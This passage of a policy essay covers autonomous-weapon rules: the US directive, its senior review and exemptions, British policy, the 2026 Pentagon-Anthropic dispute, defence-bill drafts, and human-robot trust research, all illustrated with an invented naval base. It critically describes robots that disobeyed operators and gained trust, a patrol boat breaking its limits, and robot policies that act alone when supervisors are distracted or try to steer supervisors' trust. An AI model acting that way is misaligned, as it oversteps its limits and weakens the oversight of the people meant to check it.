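Every weapon in these categories must pass tests of its hardware and software under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". When engineers later change the system, they must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order separate tests of each new operating state. The drafters deliberately set the aim as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, rather than eliminating them at the expense of its function.

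The directive requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive gives no figure in hours or kilometres. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit duration and area for everyone, whereas US policy leaves those limits to the commander, so a careless commander could set very wide ones and the weapon would still comply.

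Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. But only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person end an engagement in time. The directive doesn't require a constant radio link, so an autonomous weapon that is out of contact may have to stop itself.

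### The senior review

Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

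At the development stage, the officials check whether the design allows for appropriate judgment, how it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence, including test results, operator training, a completed legal review, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Engineers must also show they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

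Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that select materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in local defence of a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that select materiel in defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
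- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

An exempt weapon must still pass its tests and a legal review. The directive also calls for a written record of why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders need approval to use or modify the weapon in ways that fall outside the exemption.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the officials who would have conducted it. The waiver does not cover testing or each service's own legal review. The clause does not define urgency or set an expiration date for the waiver. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of every waiver.

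### Two machines at the naval base

Suppose the invented naval base belongs to the US Navy. Its patrol drone carries a camera and no weapon, so the directive doesn't apply to it, even if the drone chooses where to fly and what to report. Yet the supervisor may approve an interceptor launch mainly because of the drone's report. One could argue that a drone whose reports guide an interceptor is part of the interceptor's weapon system. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary and contains no rule about sensors on separate vehicles, so officials have to decide what the system includes. If they define it narrowly around the interceptor, the directive won't cover most of the machines that influence the launch decision.

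The interceptor is a weapon, and its treatment changes with its use.

| How the base uses the interceptor | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approves each target before launch | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, if the interceptor has no intended autonomous mode |
| It launches at drones attacking the base unless the supervisor vetoes | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed, if the attack is time-critical or massed |
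| It launches at drones attacking the base and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Needed |
| It hunts drones far along the coast, with a supervisor watching | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed |
| It selects people as targets | Autonomous, supervised or not | Needed |

The second row is surprising because the base could move its interceptors from approval to veto, from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, without any of the senior officials reviewing the change. The ICRC's limits would forbid that change for the commercial drone over the fuel store.

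That exemption depends on facts that somebody has to judge. The drone may be a time-critical attack or no attack at all. The interceptor counts as operator-supervised only if the supervisor can end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which may not be possible in practice if the supervisor is busy with the unlit boat. Force against the boat would be harder to fit within the exemption, because a fisherman aboard isn't materiel, even though the boat is.

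### Objections to the review

Critics often say that no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared. The public evidence for this is thin, and even if it is true, there are two possible explanations. The forces may have bought only defensive weapons and weapons whose targets a person selects, which do not need the review. Or programme managers may have designed or described their weapons so as to avoid it. The written records of exemptions would help to show which explanation is right, but Congress has instead required the Pentagon, since the defense act for fiscal year 2025, to report yearly on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

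A better-documented objection is that some weapons that can act alone count as semi-autonomous only because of how forces choose to use them. Just Security gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can use the company's software to recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator *on* the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts a person *in* the loop.

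Defenders of the directive can fairly reply that doctrine still restrains commanders. A commander who switched such a weapon to act alone without approval, outside the exemptions, would be breaking the department's rules. The weak point is the word "intended", which makes the exemption depend on what the buyer means to do with the weapon, while the software may be capable of much more. If the interceptors lost their radio link during an attack, the base would be under great pressure to use whatever mode still worked, and the testers might never have tried that mode.

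It is also unclear what counts as a "specific target group". Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation. If they may, the machines are selecting the targets, because the group the commander selected no longer exists. Every network faces some version of this problem, because there is always a delay between the sensor's report and the weapon's arrival.

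Another difficulty is that officials review weapons, but a network spreads its decisions over many machines. The drafters did consider networks, since they required tests for emergent behaviour and included "networked defense" in the exemptions. But a software update to the base's central module could change which contacts reach the interceptor, and whether that is a change to the weapon again depends on what officials count as part of the weapon.

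The most practical objection is that the department reviews its own weapons, and some of the officials who approve a weapon are also responsible for getting weapons into service. That makes the testing office more important, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for the director of operational testing by two-thirds. The case for leaving judgment to commanders depends on someone having already found out how the weapon behaves, and a testing office with a third of its money will find out less.

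### The British version

British policy also rejects a fixed human role, but it covers more of the network. The Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on the subject is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, issued in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

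For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This may be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Like the American standard, the policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate".

The larger difference is that the US directive covers weapons, whereas JSP 936 covers AI across defence, armed or not. At a British naval base, JSP 936 would cover the patrol drone's image classifier and any AI in the central module, while the US directive might cover neither. JSP 936 also requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, which gives an investigator a first person to question. It is the better starting point for a network in which unarmed machines do most of the selecting,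 but its wide coverage does not guarantee that anyone will examine the combined system as closely as US officials are supposed to examine a single weapon.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic put the American rules in the news. The Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage rules but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical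 for national defence, but said that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court denied Anthropic's request for a stay, which undid the injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service.

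No frontier model is publicly known to be running inside a US autonomous weapon, so the argument was about who sets the limits. Those who trust commanders and official review will see no place for a supplier's veto, because company executives are outside the chain of command and testing ought to catch an unreliable model. Anthropic's side can answer that a model's maker may know better than the buyer how it fails.

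The two sides were closer on reliability than the lawsuits suggest, because a model as unreliable as Amodei described ought to fail the directive's tests. But "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than the directive. The senior review is departmental policy, which the department can rewrite.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to review and update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI.

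A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions. They covered:

- how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that follows a recommendation from decision-support software;
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries would exploit autonomous-weapon incidents to undermine US access to bases and airspace abroad;
- how it was balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate a system into causing such an incident;
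- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries;
- whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory;
- which staff were responsible for limiting civilian harm.

This is a military argument for careful review. If a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to US forces, and an enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick the weapon into killing civilians there. Supporters of faster fielding tend to focus on the harm caused by delay, but Gallego argues that haste can also reduce US military reach.

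No revised directive had become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it, since the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days but doesn't require it to tell the public. On the public record, the 2023 text is still the policy.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved to speed up purchases of weapons like the base's interceptor. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons already skip the senior review, so ordinary testing and legal review are their main checks. If the Pentagon saves time by shortening those checks, the interceptor could reach the base with very little scrutiny.

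### The defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would write the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by reissuing a directive. The draft would also specify what "appropriate" requires. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, supply adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

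These provisions would not require a human in the loop either. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's wording requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which a supervisor with a veto could satisfy. In the same draft, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

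The supervision requirement would still be a real change because, read strictly, it would leave little room for a weapon that works alone after its radio link fails, which is when many officers most want autonomy. The required records would also help investigators. After a bad launch at the naval base, they could see which sensor supplied the label and how the central module weighed it.

A House subcommittee took a different approach in May. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to revise the directive and related policies. The revision would have to cover weapons and also AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. It would therefore cover the base's central module, if that uses AI, and perhaps the patrol drone's classifier.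 But the section leaves the content of most rules to the Pentagon, and it calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after material changes to their software or data. Its scope suits networks better than the Senate draft's does, though its requirements are less firm.

Neither had become law by 8 December 2026. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a July motion to begin debate on the Senate's bill failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its version eight days later. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and the House each released a negotiated text, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal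 Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, a description that fits the base's interceptors. The June rules on supervision, termination and records will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the act that both chambers pass and the president signs.

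## The case for matching each agent's freedom to the trust it has earned

Treaty limits and official reviews settle what a machine may do before anyone uses it. Many engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, think some of these decisions should wait until the machine is in use, because its reliability changes with conditions. A camera that can tell boats from debris on a clear night may fail an hour later in fog. These engineers and researchers want each agent's autonomy to match the trust it has earned at the current task, and to fall when an error would do more harm. At the naval base, a drone with a good record might launch itself to inspect a drifting log but need approval before flying low over a crowded ferry.

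*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) sets out how a team could manage this from planning to debriefing. Its main example is search and rescue, and it mentions defence only in passing. Most of the experiments on the subject are civilian too, so they are a better guide to sending out a search drone than to launching an interceptor.

### Trust and trustworthiness

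Trust is a willingness to rely on another agent, while trustworthiness is how reliable that agent is for the task. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses a standard definition from John Lee and Katrina See (2004), who describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Because this expectation can be mistaken, Lee and See asked whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little don't use it when it would help.

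Suppose the base's thermal camera labels 19 boats in 20 correctly in clear air but only 14 in 20 in fog. If fog comes in overnight, a supervisor who accepts every label goes from having nearly calibrated trust to having far too much. Lee and See therefore also wanted trust to be specific, so that it varies between a machine's functions and adjusts to changes over time.

Calibration can be measured, at least in principle. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers uncrewed ships, recommends signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements. When the theory is applied to a supervisor's decision to accept or reject a machine's output, a false alarm means accepting a wrong output and a miss means rejecting a correct one. Many false alarms suggest overuse, and many misses suggest disuse. Counting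 how often the supervisor intervenes can't distinguish overuse from disuse, because a low count could mean either that the machine is reliable or that the supervisor is inattentive.

Webb and Hunt divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity, which includes following the rules. They also point out that the trust a task requires can change while the machine stays the same. A drone reliable enough to map an empty building may not be reliable enough to fly among civilians. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or it can use variable autonomy, which lowers the requirement by giving a person more control.

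### How the level goes up and down

A robot's level of autonomy may change because of its surroundings, its own condition, the operator's workload or the phase of the mission, according to *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), on robots that take apart car batteries. The paper cites one system that learned when to switch levels and outperformed fixed autonomy in teams of several people and robots. The hard part is deciding what evidence should trigger a switch.

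Webb and Hunt begin collecting evidence before the mission, with a short survey of how far the team trusts its robots. Trainers also explain how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. Once the mission starts nobody has time for questionnaires, so software has to infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people give a robot a task, how closely they watch it and how often they override it. Gaze, heart rate and sweat could add to the picture, though a team put together in an emergency is unlikely to be wearing the sensors. Each robot would keep two running estimates, one of its trust in its teammates and one of their trust in it. (How to combine such estimates across a whole network is a separate problem.)

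The first of those estimates may be unnecessary in a supervised network. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes an imagined mission in which a military ground vehicle works under direct control during planning and gains more freedom later. Only the human teammates extend trust, and the paper concludes that this one-way trust, within defined bounds, may be enough if the vehicle stays reliable and people keep overseeing it.

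Webb and Hunt's own experiment shows how indirect the behavioural evidence can be. Twenty-two participants each searched an area of about 200 square metres with two rovers, and the researchers interrupted communications in one condition. Changes in a participant's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the rover they used most. One participant complained that the robot hadn't come to help: "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." The measure might warn a rescue team that trust is falling, but it wouldn't work for a supervisor in a control room, who doesn't move alongside the drones.

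A more serious problem is that these signals mostly measure trust rather than trustworthiness. If the supervisor stops overriding the central module, the software will record a rise in trust, but the module may have become more accurate or the supervisor may be tired. If the supervisor is tired, a rule that raised autonomy on this evidence would give the machines more freedom just as human checking weakened.

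A better trigger is the machine's record on the same function in similar conditions. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) applies this idea to rescue drones, expressing autonomy as permissions attached to a role. A drone with permission to track a possible drowning victim starts at once, while a drone without it must wait for a person to confirm the sighting. An operator may grant more permissions to a drone that has classified objects accurately, and may revoke them, without waiting for a mistake, when the weather differs from the conditions in which engineers trained its vision software.

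Webb and Hunt want teams to write the triggers into the concept of operations, the document describing how people and machines will work together on a mission. It would state each person's responsibilities, the permitted actions, what the robots must report and when the level changes. If the software is to make the change itself, the document would include numerical thresholds. An unreliable drone near civilians would have to drop to a lower level. A robot that had to choose between watching a target building and helping a civilian to leave would pass the decision to a person. Investigators could also compare the document with what happened.

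A person can take control, a commander can order a lower level of autonomy, or the machine can hand back a decision it can't make safely. Webb and Hunt leave open who may raise the level, but it seems wise to be strict about this. If the base's drone lowers its own level by mistake, the supervisor gets an unnecessary question, but if it raises its level by mistake, it may act with nobody checking it. So any machine could reduce its own freedom, but only the supervisor could increase it, up to a limit that the supervisor can't change mid-shift.

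Returning control to a person is harder than taking it away. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a person taking over from a machine once the expected advantage of human control reaches about H/p, where H is the penalty for switching and p is the person's readiness to override. If H is 1, an alert operator with p = 0.8 steps in when the advantage reaches 1.25, while a tired or very trusting operator with p = 0.2 waits until it reaches 5. The operators who most need to step in early therefore step in last, so a design that relies on the supervisor to notice trouble will fail in the worst conditions.

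The machine can instead announce that it is handing back control, but if a drone over the fuel store does this while the supervisor is busy with the unlit boat, nobody is in control of the drone. The operating concept needs to specify what the machine does until a person accepts control, such as holding its position and keeping its camera on the target. The machine should also report why it is handing back control.

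Supervisors also differ in how their trust responds to the same events. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to data from a study with 51 participants and classed the response to performance as ambivalent in 59.2 per cent of cases, pessimistic in 32.6 per cent and optimistic in 8.2 per cent. A threshold tuned to the average supervisor would suit many people badly. The researchers plan to have the machine estimate its supervisor's trust and adjust its behaviour to guide that trust to a suitable level. This is helpful if the level matches the machine's measured reliability, but not if it is chosen to reduce interruptions, because the machine would then be managing the person who is supposed to check it.

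Webb and Hunt allow for lowering trust as well as building it, for instance with a timely warning that a task may be beyond a robot's abilities. After the mission, they would compare the trust estimates with the logs, correct the weight given to each kind of evidence, and simulate what would have happened at other levels of autonomy. This review may be the most useful part of the scheme for a naval base, because the base repeats much the same shift every night and can build a long record.

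### Plays agreed in advance

Supervisors can't adjust every permission of every machine by hand. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a solution borrowed from team sports, in which a coach and players rehearse plays and can then start one with a word. In their scheme, a play is a template for a task, with a goal, a usual sequence of steps and some details left for the machines to fill in. The supervisor can call a play as it stands or add constraints, and so decides each time how much to delegate.

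At the base, a play called "inspect" might send the nearest drone to a contact, hold the drone 50 metres away, turn on its camera and move an unarmed boat between the contact and the harbour mouth. The supervisor could add "stay north of the channel" or choose a different drone. The drone would still plan its own route. The play could not launch an interceptor, however the contact behaved.

An alternative is to give the machines only a goal, such as "find out what that is". Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), who study military teams of people and robots, observe that delegating by goal can lead robots to behave in ways people don't expect. With a play, the supervisor can predict the method as well as the aim, and so has a better chance of recognising a fault. But plays suit situations that somebody thought of beforehand, and an attacker will look for situations they don't cover.

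Cyber-security teams already use something similar. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes "playbooks" that run a fixed set of steps when software detects an attack. In one example, the system prepares to disconnect an infected computer from the network but waits for an analyst's approval if the machine is a critical server or a privileged account is involved. Whether the same playbook needs approval therefore depends on how much damage a mistake would do.

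### A formula, and why it needs caps

Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy to give a machine:

A = 1 − (w₁C + w₂R)(1 − T)

The machine's autonomy (A) depends on how complex the task is (C), how risky it is (R) and the level of trust in the machine (T), all scored from 0 to 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is 1 − A. The idea is sensible enough, since complexity and risk reduce autonomy and trust offsets the reduction.

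The problem is that the formula multiplies the bracket by 1 − trust, so when trust is high, risk has little effect on autonomy. With both weights at 0.5, complexity at 0.6, trust at 0.9 and risk at 0.2, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Multiplying by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.04, so autonomy is 0.96. If risk rises to its maximum of 1, the bracket doubles to 0.8, but autonomy falls only to 0.92.

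| Trust | Autonomy at risk 0.2 | Autonomy at risk 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mohsin and colleagues place autonomy values of about 0.9 and above in their top band, "fully autonomous" with minimal human oversight. A highly trusted machine therefore stays in that band even when a mistake would be as bad as the scale allows. Each unit of risk lowers autonomy by w₂(1 − T), so risk matters less as trust rises and has no effect when trust reaches 1.

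The formula also gives poor results when trust is low. A machine that nobody trusts gets full autonomy if its task is simple and harmless enough. If both weights are 1, which the stated ranges permit, an untrusted machine doing a complex and risky task gets an autonomy of −1, which has no meaning. Requiring the weights to add up to no more than 1 would prevent negative values.

The trust figure can also overstate how well a system has performed. Mohsin and colleagues calculate it as a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, its past performance, and its certainty. Suppose a classifier explains itself perfectly, has a performance score of 0.7, and has a certainty of 0.9. With equal weights, its trust is (1 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.87, well above its performance score. Good explanations may help an analyst catch errors, but they don't make errors less frequent, and a classifier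 can be confidently wrong.

The formula is meant for defending computer networks, where many actions can be undone, such as blocking a harmless internet address. Mohsin and colleagues recommend low autonomy for investigating previously unknown attacks, though their formula gives that result only if trust is low. They illustrate the wider framework with an AI assistant in a simulated security centre, but this doesn't test whether the formula picks the right level of autonomy.

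Changing the weights won't solve the main problem, because risk has no effect under any weights when trust is perfect. The remedy is to set a fixed cap for each function and give the machine the lower of that cap and the level its record has earned. The cap depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and even a perfect record can't raise it during a mission.

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, adopts a cap of this kind for robots in hospitals, homes and factories. A score from 0 to 1 combines how irreversible an action is, how long ago a person consented, how many robots have passed the task along and how vague the consent was. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot must ask again. Irreversible actions always need fresh human consent, whatever the score. With the weights in Haklidir's hospital example, a completely irreversible action by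 a single robot, immediately after clear consent, would score only 0.44, below the 0.45 threshold, so without this rule the robot would go ahead without asking again.

On the ten-level scale, the machine needs the supervisor's approval to act at level 5, and at level 6 it acts unless the supervisor vetoes. Caps for the naval base might look like this.

| Function | Usual level | What moves it | Cap |
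|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look | 6 | Up with a good record in similar weather, down in fog or near people | 7 |
| Warn an intruder by light or loudspeaker | 5 | Up if past warnings went to the right boats, down if the camera view is poor | 6 |
| Launch an interceptor at an uncrewed drone | 5 | Down if the sensors disagree about the target | 5 |
| Use force against a boat that may have people aboard | 4 | Down if nobody has a clear picture of the deck | 4 |

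People have to choose these numbers, which can't be derived from the trust record. A commander under the US directive might set the interceptor's cap at 6, and a treaty could require a lower one. Supporters of earned trust can accept either cap, since their method applies only below it.

The cap also has to survive a failure of the software that calculates trust. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) discusses drone swarms whose members score each other's behaviour to detect compromised drones. It argues that these scores are useful but can't replace a separate guard, close to the motors or other moving parts, that can reject an unsafe command when the coordinating software is untrustworthy. At the base, a physical interlock on the interceptor's launcher would do this better than another software check in the central module.

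### Robots that ask for help

Two experiments from Michigan State University tested robots that change their behaviour according to the supervisor's trust. In the first, Mangalindan and colleagues had people supervise a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves. The robot could try alone or ask the supervisor to take over with a joystick, and the supervisor could interrupt at any time. The team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupted and −4 if it failed. The researchers set the robot's success rate at 97 per cent for easy objects and 75 per cent for those behind an obstacle.

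They used data from 33 participants, each of whom completed 71 trials, to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. On hard tasks, supervisors with high trust let the robot continue 94 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those with low trust. Success on a hard task restored lost trust with a probability of 0.64, but success on an easy task did not restore it. Trust also appeared to recover when the robot asked for help on a hard task, but the probability was only 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so the effect may not exist.

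The researchers then calculated the best policy for the robot. It should never ask for help on easy tasks, and should act alone on hard ones only if there is more than about a 73% chance that the supervisor's trust is high. In a second round, 18 new participants worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the one that didn't, a statistically significant difference. Participants also reported more trust in the robot that asked, with an average survey score of 50.7 against 44.9.

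This is decent evidence that a robot can do better by taking its supervisor into account. But the comparison robot never asked, and the experiment didn't include one that always asked on hard tasks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from tracking trust and how much from asking.

Supporters of earned trust should also dislike that the policy has the robot act alone on hard tasks when trust is high, although it fails a quarter of them whether anyone trusts it or not. Under the model's scoring, acting alone on a hard task is worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if the supervisor doesn't interrupt and nothing if the supervisor does, while asking is worth 1 point. Acting alone therefore scores better on average if the supervisor will leave the robot alone more than 80 per cent of the time. In the model, the supervisor does so 94 per cent of the time when trust is high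 and 43 per cent when it is low, so the overall chance reaches 80 per cent when the probability of high trust is about 0.73, which is the threshold the researchers found. So the robot responds to the chance of interruption, and trust matters mainly because it predicts that chance.

In the same calculation, the better choice depends heavily on the penalty for failure. If the penalty were more than 5 points instead of 4, asking would score better on every hard task, even with a supervisor who never interrupted. For an interceptor, where a failure may mean shooting down the wrong aircraft, any reasonable penalty would keep the robot permanently in the asking mode. A cap has the same effect and is easier to inspect than a penalty inside an optimiser.

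The second study, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), gave supervisors a side task of keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. This is closer to conditions at the base, where the supervisor always has something else to watch. Eleven participants rated their trust after each trial on an 11-point scale. The average was 7.37 after the robot succeeded alone, 7.03 after it asked for help, 6.60 after it failed and 6.17 after the supervisor interrupted it. Compared with succeeding alone, asking for help lowered trust only a little, and much less than failing did.

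Only five people took part in the final comparison, so the results are no more than encouraging. The robot that adapted to the participants had a median score of 65.75, against 57 for one that always acted alone, and supervisors interrupted it 16 times in total, compared with 23 for the other.

Supervisors with a side task interrupted the robot at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier study without one. The researchers suggest that divided attention may be the reason. On hard tasks, the better the supervisor was doing at the side task, the less trust the robot needed before it acted alone, because an absorbed supervisor was unlikely to interrupt. This improves the score in a grocery game, but in a security network it would give machines more freedom when the supervisor was looking elsewhere, which is close to the opposite of what variable autonomy is for.

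### Whether people delegate on apparent competence

Critics of trust-based delegation can point out that people rarely know how competent a machine is, only how competent it has looked. Haklidir raises the concern that people may hand over authority because a robot seems able, rather than because they have thought about what they are authorising, and cites an experiment reported in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2025).

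That experiment had 373 Italian-speaking participants, after the researchers excluded 127 for rushing or failing an attention check. Each participant went online and instructed a small humanoid robot, shown in videos, to build a tower from four pieces. In the eight versions of the experiment, the robot either succeeded or failed, followed instructions literally or did extra steps unasked, and was friendly or surly. Participants then said how closely they would direct the robot in building another tower.

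Competence had the largest effect. On a five-point measure of delegation, the robot that had succeeded averaged 3.91 and the one that had failed 2.64, a large difference by the usual standards (d = 0.88). Friendliness made people feel warmer towards the robot, but neither friendliness nor initiative had an overall effect on how much they delegated. People did tend to welcome initiative more from a competent robot than from an incompetent one, at least when the robot was friendly.

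This is partly reassuring, since people responded to results more than to charm. But "competence" here meant success or failure at a single task, and a robot that succeeds three times in four will look competent to three-quarters of the people who watch it once. The full model also explained only 18.3 per cent of the variation in delegation, leaving most of the differences between people unexplained. Participants were answering a question about toy towers, with nothing at stake.

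People can also overlook bad conduct when the outcome is good. *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* reports four online experiments in which some robots disobeyed the participant. Robots that disobeyed to get the participant a better result generally gained trust. A patrol boat that left its assigned area and caught an intruder might likewise gain trust, although it had broken its operating limits. Webb and Hunt treat integrity as part of trust, which is a useful safeguard here because a breach can then count against the machine even when it led to a good result.

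The objection rules out any scheme that sets autonomy by how much the supervisor trusts the machine. It is much weaker against a scheme that uses the machine's measured record, kept separately for each function and set of conditions, and treats the supervisor's feelings only as a warning that trust may no longer match the record. The difficulty with this second scheme is getting enough evidence. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Three hundred correct inspections would show that a drone's error rate is probably below 1 per cent, and the base could collect that many in a few months. But it might launch an interceptor only twice a year, which is too seldom to build a comparable record in any useful time.

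The record will also be incomplete. If the camera misclassifies a swimmer as a seal and nobody checks, the error is never logged and the camera's score goes up. The base would have to test its machines with staged intrusions and have people check a random sample of what the sensors discarded. Even then, machines could earn freedom mainly in frequent work such as searching, pointing cameras and sorting alerts. They could hardly earn it for the use of force, because a well-run base would almost never have them use it and so would have little record to judge them by.

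## The case for wide delegation when links fail and time is short

If machines can almost never be authorized to use force on their own, a person has to approve each use, which requires time, attention and a working connection to the machine. An enemy can interfere with all three. Supporters of wide delegation therefore want commanders to authorize machines before the mission starts to do more without further approval, including some engagements.

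Suppose the invented naval base has bought more interceptors, and one night twenty small drones cross the shore together. A jammer, which drowns out radio signals, cuts the links to the patrol drones and boats. The supervisor can't examine all twenty tracks before the first drone reaches the fuel store. If every interceptor waits for approval, most of the attackers will get through, and a safeguard meant to protect human life will put the sailors sleeping nearby in danger.

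Advocates of wide delegation argue that a rule requiring a live link lets the enemy disable the weapon by cutting the link. They point out that ships and bases already have defences that fire automatically, and they expect a force that waits for human decisions to lose to one that doesn't. They also argue that there are too few people to steer thousands of machines, and that a tired guard may make more mistakes than software would.

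### Who makes the case

Most officials argue for speed and large numbers of machines, which are hard to get without delegating more, but few say openly that a machine should fire without approval. *Autonomous Warfare*, a web page from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, promises to replace troops in danger with machines and to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass". A report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls autonomous uncrewed systems a force multiplier that reduces the risk to personnel, and warns that the United States could lose its ability to deter and win wars if purchasing is slow.

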